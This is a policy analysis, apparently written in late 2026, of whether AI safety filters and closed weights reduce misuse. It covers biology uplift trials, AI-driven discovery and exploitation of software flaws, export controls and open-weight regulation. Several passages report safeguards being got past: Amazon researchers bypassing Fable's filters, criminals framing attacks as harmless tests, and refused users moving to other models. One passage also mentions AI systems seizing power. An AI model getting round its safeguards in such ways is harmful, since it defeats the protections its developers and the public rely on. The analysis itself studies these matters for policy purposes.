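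Developers can make exceptions for people they trust. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's full reasoning through an API, along with a "railfree" version of the model. In exchange for this and other sensitive information, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its account of the results.

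## Does less restricted access change what people achieve?

The evidence is mostly indirect. In one study, AI models greatly improved novices' answers to computer-based biology problems. In a laboratory trial, novices with models were no more likely to finish all the assigned work than novices without them. Security teams using Mythos Preview have found record numbers of flaws. But none of this work compared similar groups of people using the same model with and without its filters.

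### How an uplift study works

A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task when they can use a model, whereas a benchmark usually scores a model working alone. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, give a random half of them access to AI models, and set both halves the same tasks. Ideally, whoever scores the results doesn't know which group produced them.

The other half, the control group, can still use the internet. People without a chatbot can read textbooks and watch videos, so the model's contribution is only the improvement over ordinary searching.

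Let *I* be the success rate with only the internet. As in the first section, *A* is the result with a closed model's safeguards on, and *B* is the result with them off. An uplift study measures *A* − *I* or *B* − *I*, depending on which version of the model participants get. A study must include both versions to measure the safety gap, *B* − *A*.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested biology novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without them. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding or design task each. Participants had up to 13 hours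 for some tasks. Those with AI access could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so participants with models got about three and a half times as many answers right. The study's larger figure, 4.16 times, is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

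| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Models gave no advantage on the long design problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add. But models also refused some requests on this problem, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the cause is uncertain.

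Novices using models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison probably overstates the novices' advantage. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%.

The models had their safeguards on, yet 89.6% of participants with access gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues inferred this from participants' written comments, so someone who never mentioned safeguards counts as having had no difficulty. Participants could also take a refused question to another company's model. The models date from 2025, before Anthropic introduced the much broader filters on Fable 5, which would probably have been harder to get past.

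Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because they had no group using the same models without safeguards and so couldn't measure how much better such a group would have done.

They also observed that a plausible but wrong answer often hinders a user more than a refusal does, because a refusal prompts a determined person to look elsewhere. The objection to hidden restrictions like Fable 5's is that wrong answers would also mislead legitimate users.

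### Novices in a laboratory

Benchmark results also gave reason to expect large gains in the laboratory. According to METR (2026), o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A METR researcher then helped Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, test whether novices could use this kind of help to do practical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this trial. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly split into two groups: 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

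Together, the tasks modelled how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus used in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the chance of finishing by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

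There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, the group with models succeeded more often than the control group (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days earlier on average. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

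Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 results probably rule out an effect that large for the models of the time, but much stronger models have appeared since.

### Why the two studies differ

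Participants in the computer-based study had safeguards on and gained about 12 percentage points, while those in the laboratory study had classifiers off and did 1.4 points worse than the control group on the main outcome. The safeguards can't explain this difference, because that would imply that filters help people succeed, which is absurd. The tasks and participants were too different for a comparison of the two results to show what effect the safeguards had.

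Participants in the computer-based study could often get a question right by copying a model's answer, but those in the laboratory still had to keep cells alive and handle tiny volumes of liquid, even with correct instructions. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. Models also made mistakes that a beginner couldn't spot. For example, their answers to questions about assembling DNA frequently included wrong sequences and materials.

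Improvements in one part of a long task are also hard to see in the completion rate for the whole task. Suppose that 12% of the people who succeed at growing cells go on to complete the other two core tasks, with or without models. At the trial's success rates for growing cells, 6.6% of the control group (0.553 × 0.12) would complete all three tasks, compared with 8.3% of the group with models (0.688 × 0.12). In a group of 77, the difference is about one person.

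Removing a filter therefore probably matters more for work on a computer, where the model can do most of the job, than for work that depends on manual skill. But both studies tested novices. A trained biologist might gain more from an unfiltered model than a beginner would, because she already has the laboratory skills and can recognise a wrong sequence. Neither study measured what professionals lose when a filter blocks their work.

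### What defenders found with Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing gave some cybersecurity defenders a much stronger model than the public had. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its roughly 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a weaker source, adds that Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs and that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The partners may also have put more people and money into the search, so these results may not be due entirely to the model.

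Finding flaws was faster than fixing them. By late May, software maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributed the low figure partly to timing, since maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually have to fix a flaw before it is disclosed.

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, gives the most detailed account in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Through 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. It had found 271 of these with Mythos Preview and fixed them in a single release, and it rated 180 of them as high severity. Mozilla also used the model to find roughly a third of another 111 of the 423 bugs, which brings the model's total to about 308, or 73%.

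Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier search with the publicly available Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 flaws. Anthropic says that this search took two weeks and that 14 of the flaws were high severity. The twelvefold increase in fixes with Mythos Preview doesn't measure the difference between the models alone, because Mozilla also changed its methods between the two searches. It built software that had models test suspected bugs and discard those they couldn't reproduce, and it ran many searches in parallel. Mozilla credits both the better models and its better techniques, and says that it also found many serious bugs by running public models in the new software.

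### How much of this work would a filter allow?

Mozilla didn't report testing a filtered model on the same code, but its description of the work gives some indication of how one might perform. Mozilla gives the model part of Firefox's source code and asks it to find a bug and write a test that triggers the bug. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits, because it can judge a bug's severity from how the program crashes.

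Much of this is source-code searching, which Fable has allowed since September. The June version would probably have blocked more. Even the current version might block some of Mozilla's searches for ways out of the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. In these searches, the model assumes that an attacker already controls the isolated part of the browser, then tries to break out of it, which looks a lot like writing an exploit.

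A model can also be useful for defence without being good at attacks. Opus 4.6 was far more successful at finding flaws in Firefox than at exploiting them. In a test by Anthropic, it tried several hundred times to turn flaws into exploits, at a cost of about $4,000, and succeeded in only two cases. A team like Mozilla's can therefore do much of its work with a filtered model, provided the filter allows source-code searches.

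### What researchers achieved in the attacker's role

The best evidence on open-weight models and exploits is the Firefox study by Ament and colleagues, which Epoch AI published on 29 October. In it, GLM-5.3 exploited flaws before the fixes reached users. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says that the model needed 12 to 48 hours for each of the six releases. Each time, it also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying the same on Google's Chrome and failed, though a stronger model might succeed.

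Anthropic ran similar tests with closed models. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, and Anthropic's public models could also build some once the company turned off their safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards had kept attackers from using an ability that would help them. Attackers who use GLM-5.3 don't need a developer to turn off safeguards.

Neither experiment measured human uplift, because neither had a group of people attempting the same work without AI. Skilled specialists could already work backwards from a fix to a flaw, but they were scarce. The models probably helped mainly by making the work cheaper and less dependent on those specialists. The results don't show how well a person without security training would do with GLM-5.3, because researchers designed the system in which the model worked.

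### The flaws disclosed in October 2026

Security practitioners called October 2026 "Black October" after several serious problems became public within days of each other. The most widespread affected PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a server.

Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the security firm Calif found the PHP flaws with OpenAI models and that Google's security company Wiz found them with in-house models. Researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004 but could not make one work.

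The evidence that AI helped is weaker for the other October problems. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* says AI probably helped find serious flaws in the software tool GitLab and the programming language Java. An Indian company that issues security certificates said only that someone had "possibly" used AI to discover its weak encryption keys.

Details of the PHP flaws leaked more than 12 hours before a fix was due. According to Sundararajan, Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks then rose from thousands to millions. Attackers may have used AI to work out the details, but the number of attempts doesn't show how many did, which models they used or how many attacks succeeded.

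The October flaws were part of a much larger rise. In June, major software companies and open-source projects published about 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that by 13 November the year's total of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the figure for all of 2025. AI's share of that total is unknown. NDTV cites a count of 1,061 flaws credited to AI in the first half of the year, but such counts vary widely. Microsoft fixed a record 1,411 flaws in its October update, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes to the company's own use of AI.

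Confirmed attacks have risen much less. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that hackers had exploited 245 flaws in 2025 and 283 in roughly the first ten months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 340, up about 40%, while the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled. However, evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, and a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure how many victims hackers attacked through each one.

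In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz attributes the limited damage to security testers and well-meaning hackers having carried out most of the important break-ins, and he doesn't expect this to last. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert treats October as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like the system working, because more people are now fixing software.

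Criminals have used closed models too. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a report that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with models from Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company. The hackers apparently got past some safeguards by presenting the attacks as a harmless test. It is not known whether they would have achieved more with unfiltered models, or could have managed with Moonshot's open-weight model alone.

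### What a direct comparison would look like

Anthropic's tests of Fable and Mythos compare the same model with and without its outer filters, but they measure the model working alone. A direct study of what people achieve would need four groups.

| Group | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet only | *I* |
| 2 | Internet and Fable, with fallback | *A* |
| 3 | Internet and Mythos | *B* |
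| 4 | Internet and an open-weight model without safeguards | *C* |

As before, *B* − *A* is how much the filters reduce what people achieve, and *C* − *A* is the gain from downloading a model. Including an internet-only group, *I*, also gives *A* − *I*, the help that the filtered model still provides beyond the internet alone.

Penetration testers would be good participants, because Fable blocks much of their work by design. They could attack a test network built for the study, so nobody else would be at risk. The researchers should record every block and how long each task takes. They should also count anyone who gives up as having failed, as Hong and colleagues did, because a filter may affect those people most.

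The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% would take about 170 testers per group, or 680 in all. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, which is closer to the success rates in the laboratory trial, would take about 430 per group. The researchers could manage with fewer people if each tester did different tasks under all four conditions in random order.

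The effect of filters on misuse would be harder to study in biology. Researchers can't ask people to make a dangerous virus, and a harmless stand-in may not trigger the filter. If it doesn't, the filtered group would do as well as the unfiltered one, and researchers would wrongly conclude that filters make no difference to misuse. It is easier to measure how much filters hinder legitimate biologists, because researchers could use routine tasks that filters are known to block, such as designing proteins for an antivenom.

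The researchers would also have to decide whether people in the Fable group may use another company's model after Fable's filter blocks a request. Forbidding this would isolate the filter's effect. Allowing it would probably make the measured effect smaller, but closer to what happens outside a study. Either version would need Anthropic's cooperation, because only Anthropic can approve the participants for Mythos.

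## What do these gaps imply for access policy?

Nobody has run such a study, so governments and developers are setting access rules without a direct measure of what filters prevent. They disagree about who should get the weights of capable models and about what to do in the months before open-weight models catch up. Much of this disagreement depends on factual questions, some of which have at least partial answers.

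### Four positions on release

Supporters of open release put the burden of proof on those who would restrict it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue for judging a release by its marginal risk, which would require critics to name a particular threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show how much risk the model adds. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor them and act if the evidence changed. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security.

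AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies this reasoning to the danger of AI systems seizing power. If the closed models are under control, a lead of about six months gives people time to notice the danger and plan for it. The post therefore concludes that there is no need to spend political capital on an immediate ban, though it doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run.

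Others want developers to withhold the weights of any model above some level of capability. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* examines the defences against misuse proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It argues that nearly all of these defences rely on criminals being unable to get the weights, but anyone can download an open model anonymously. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai applies a milder version of this position by setting stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones.

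Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models and adjust access according to who the verified user is. This lets them give a power company's security team abilities that they deny to unverified users, and withdraw those abilities if something goes wrong. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk", though he wants safety tests for all powerful models. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they benefit commercially from this position.

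| Position | Factual question it depends on |
|---|---|
| Publish unless someone shows marginal risk | How much does a release add to what attackers can already use? |
| Use the lag to prepare | Can defenders find, fix and install enough in that time? |
| Withhold weights above a threshold | Can a test pick out the dangerous models, and will every leading developer comply? |
| Keep weights closed and vary access | Do the filters hold, and do legitimate users get what they need? |

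### The export controls of June 2026

The most drastic access decision so far concerned a closed model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards to find software flaws.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the order was an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use the models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. A senior White House official told Politico that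 the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same work. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made this point in an open letter.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained its stricter classifier to block Amazon's technique. According to the letter lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

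### Judging a model against the alternatives

Officials didn't publish any comparison of Fable with other models or publicly name a specific threat. The shutdown probably had little security benefit against the behaviour Amazon had demonstrated, because anyone could get the same help from a model that was still available. On 16 June, four days into the shutdown, Z.ai released the more capable GLM-5.2, which anyone abroad could download.

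Still, Anthropic's comparison doesn't settle whether the government was right to worry. Fable's filters restrict a model that is very good at building exploits, and a wider bypass could have unlocked that ability, whereas Kimi K2.7 has no stronger ability to unlock. Amazon's technique gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have, but it was a sign that the filters had weak points, and officials had to guess how serious those were. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which suggests that officials were too pessimistic.

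Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can discover it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, which measures marginal risk. The score for the number of attacks addresses the separate concern about a wider bypass. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have used the same criteria in their dispute.

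The choice of comparison matters just as much when a developer publishes weights, and the fair comparison is with tools that attackers can actually get. Those include a closed model only to the extent that its filters fail. By that standard, GLM-5.3 added a good deal in August, because Kimi K3, an open-weight model attackers could already use, had never reached the last stage of an exploit in government tests in July. GLM-5.3 offered nothing new compared with the best closed models, since Mythos Preview could already build complete exploits in April, but few attackers could use Mythos Preview.

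Amazon's Ergo probably added much less risk in December, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already downloadable and scored higher on general ability. This remains a presumption until someone compares the two models on hacking and biology. A marginal-risk rule therefore favours most releases, but not those that set a new capability record, and it can allow a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one.

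### When an open-weight model catches up with a filter

A filter's benefit shrinks when people can download a model with the same ability, but its cost to legitimate users continues. Suppose a filter prevents harm worth *h* a month until an open-weight model matches the blocked ability after *L* months. It costs legitimate users *c* a month for the *T* months it stays in place. If *T* is longer than *L* and the filter prevents nothing after the match, then

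net benefit = *hL* − *cT*.

If an open-weight model matches the filtered model after 6 months, keeping the filter for 12 months is worthwhile only if *h* is more than twice *c*. Some attackers, however, will lack the chips or skill to run the open-weight model. If the filter still prevents a quarter as much harm per month in the last 6 months as it did in the first 6, its benefit over the year is 6*h* + 1.5*h*, or 7.5*h*, and *h* only needs to be more than 1.6 times *c*.

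No one has measured *h*. Researchers have measured refusal rates, which are one part of *c*, but not the value of the work that refusals prevent. The formula still helps identify which filters are hardest to justify. GLM-5.3 reproduces known flaws about as well as Mythos 5, so blocking that task on Fable would now do little to stop attackers. But GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, and Mythos has improved since. Fable's filter on exploits therefore still denies attackers a capability that they can't get from a model they can download.

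This suggests that the limit could move as open-weight models improve. A developer could allow the public whatever the best open-weight model can already do and block only what goes beyond it. The developer can also check records of how people use its closed model, but not of how they use GLM-5.3 on their own machines. A developer can't set a model to be exactly as good as GLM-5.3, but it can approximate that by giving blocked users a better fallback model. Opus 5, for example, is much better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits, so the choice of fallback roughly determines how much ability those users get, provided the fallback's own filters let the work through.

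The case for a long delay is stronger in biology. Software companies can repair a flaw within weeks of learning about it, but the human body can't be patched, and one successful attack could kill a great many people. Other defences exist, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends one of them, stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. There is no published estimate of *L* for biology. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks. This is some evidence against a large *h*, though newer models may help more.

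### Are a few months enough to prepare?

Defenders had about 20 weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Large software makers such as Mozilla used the time well.

Others were slower, and by late May they had fixed only a small share of the serious flaws reported to them. For a flaw reported then, the usual 90-day period ended in late August, just as GLM-5.3 became available. A four-month lag allows for one such period and leaves about a month for both finding the flaws and installing the fixes. A seven-month lag leaves more time, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year could miss either deadline.

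Fixes also create risk, because attackers can work backwards from them to the flaws they repair, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Preparation therefore has to include updating software faster as well as finding more flaws.

Preparation time is most useful to people who can get the stronger model, and only a small share of defenders could. Saxe concludes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that policy should focus on getting AI to defenders quickly, even if some attackers also reach closed models. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, Andrei Kucharavy, security lead for the Swiss open model Apertus, similarly argues that open models could help defenders who have no access to Mythos.

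Some governments already doubt that they can keep these abilities from attackers. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action. Uren (2026) reads it as an admission that powerful hacking tools can no longer be limited to well-meaning users, and agrees. The call came two months before GLM-5.3, so the agencies were right to hurry. But Uren's conclusion goes too far if it means that limits achieve nothing, since 20 weeks of restricted access let Mozilla and others fix flaws that attackers could otherwise have exploited.

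### Irreversible releases and thresholds

A developer can still publish a model's weights after waiting three months but can't take them back after publishing them, so uncertainty about the model's dangers is a reason to wait. That reason is weaker if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, because waiting would then do very little to keep the capability restricted.

Governments have more influence before the weights exist. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is computing power for training. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

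A threshold for withholding weights has to identify dangerous models, and size does not do this reliably. China's draft export rules, for example, use two trillion parameters (another word for weights) as one of their limits. Kimi K3 exceeds that limit with 2.8 trillion, yet it never completed an exploit in the July tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that none of Z.ai's models exceeds two trillion, so this limit would not have covered GLM-5.3, which can complete exploits. A developer could also build a model just under the limit. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, though the tests have to include versions with the refusals removed.

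The threshold also has to apply to all leading developers. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro did little to limit attackers, who could already download a DeepSeek model that was better at hacking. Similarly, if the US had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available.

Withholding weights would raise costs for legitimate users too. Revolut, a European online bank, says it cut its coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* A threshold that affected only the few strongest models would preserve most of that saving, since older models would remain available.

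Closed access has the opposite weakness because it is easy to reverse. The June order took Fable away from customers around the world in one evening. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that such a "switch" would harm American companies as well as the economies that rely on them. A foreign hospital choosing a model has to weigh the risk of losing access to a closed model against the lower capability of an open-weight model that nobody can turn off.

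### An advocate of open models reconsiders

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, has checked an earlier claim of his against the events of the autumn. He had written that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in risk. His main evidence was that there was little public sign of harm more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which he judged to have reached Mythos's level. He added that people who warned about open weights had made a prediction that events could disprove.

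On 30 October, after the serious flaws disclosed that month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim, "but I'm nervous about it", and noted that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He also checked whether people had really predicted a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Lambert considers that exaggerated. He finds Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast of "chaos" more reasonable, though he thinks the chaos has so far been confined to people running large digital products.

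He now regrets the word "fine". He expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gives more credit to the safety researchers who described it that way. He still thinks an exploit alone is far from causing real harm. To use GLM-5.3's Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker also has to get people to visit a malicious website.

The October disclosures are weak evidence for or against open weights. The researchers who found the PHP flaws used closed models, and nobody has shown that open-weight models caused the attacks that followed. Evidence of attacks can also take months to appear, so a lack of reported attacks in September doesn't prove much.

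A larger problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge an April leak is that defenders had already spent 20 weeks repairing software with Mythos Preview when GLM-5.3 came out. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of those repairs. The calm after GLM-5.3 may therefore show that the delay worked, which would support AISI's position. Lambert himself makes a similar argument in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which calls the delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing" that allows for monitoring while open models thrive.

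### The US executive order

The main US policy is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

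Parts of the order follow the idea of using the lag to prepare. It calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes this clause as the most important part of the order and says it rules out a regulator that approves AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. It adds that the order still creates the testing system that a mandatory scheme would need.

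Adam Conner disagrees about what happened next, arguing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, that the government's steps together create a licensing system, though no single step does. Ten days after the order, the government forced Fable off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner argues that these steps have this combined effect because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

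Both readings can be correct. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under separate export laws. The order therefore creates no licence, but a company that refuses a government request knows that officials have other powers. The evidence for calling this a licensing system is still limited to two cases, both from before the framework was finished. The Fable controls also followed a report of a bypass rather than a refusal to submit a model for review.

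The dispute is hard to settle because the administration did not publish the framework it completed in early August. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for organisations such as AISI, which tests American models before release. Heath (2026) objects in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking.

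The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. Exempt models could still face review if their capabilities increase sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

The exemption makes sense if the aim is to examine the most capable models first, since those are closed. But review before release matters more for open-weight models. The government can test a closed model after release and ask its developer to fix or withdraw it, as it did with Fable. A review of an open-weight model can help prevent misuse only if it happens before release. Reviewing such a model only after its abilities have jumped would therefore be too late, unless the developer reports the jump before publishing the weights.

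These rules may change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to require more reporting of safety incidents. Conner accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, including an open-weight one, but wants public disclosure and court review. A law requiring a license to publish weights could also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building in free-speech protections anyway.

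The US has not restricted Chinese open-weight models. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of these models (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). A disclosure rule would discourage some businesses from using them, but it would not stop attackers, who have no reason to comply.

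### Open-source models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models and waives some of these duties for open-source models. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

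According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, an exempt developer doesn't have to maintain technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still has to follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

A model needs more than published weights to be exempt. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the other conditions, including a free and open-source licence, public information on the model's architecture and use, and no charge for the model. According to Slaughter and May, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Many models that people call open source would therefore not be exempt.

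A model that poses "systemic risk" loses the exemption even if it meets every condition, and its developer has to notify the EU's AI Office. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the largest Chinese models, which would put them above that threshold. The Act thus comes closer than the US framework to treating capable open-weight models like capable closed ones, though it doesn't forbid anyone to publish their weights. Like other thresholds based on training, the Act's is an imperfect guide to risk, because a smaller, better-trained model can be more dangerous than a larger one.

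People who modify a model can also take on duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating them as its provider if their changes use more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes far less, so someone who publishes a copy altered this way would normally stay below the limit.

### China's draft export rules

The supply of open weights depends most on China's decisions, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models. In July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for keeping AI secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned against focusing only on the call for open source, and argued that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with control.

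On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
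- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures

ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the size threshold. The ranking condition could cover many more models, because the draft names no ranking body and counts several measures, such as safety and usage.

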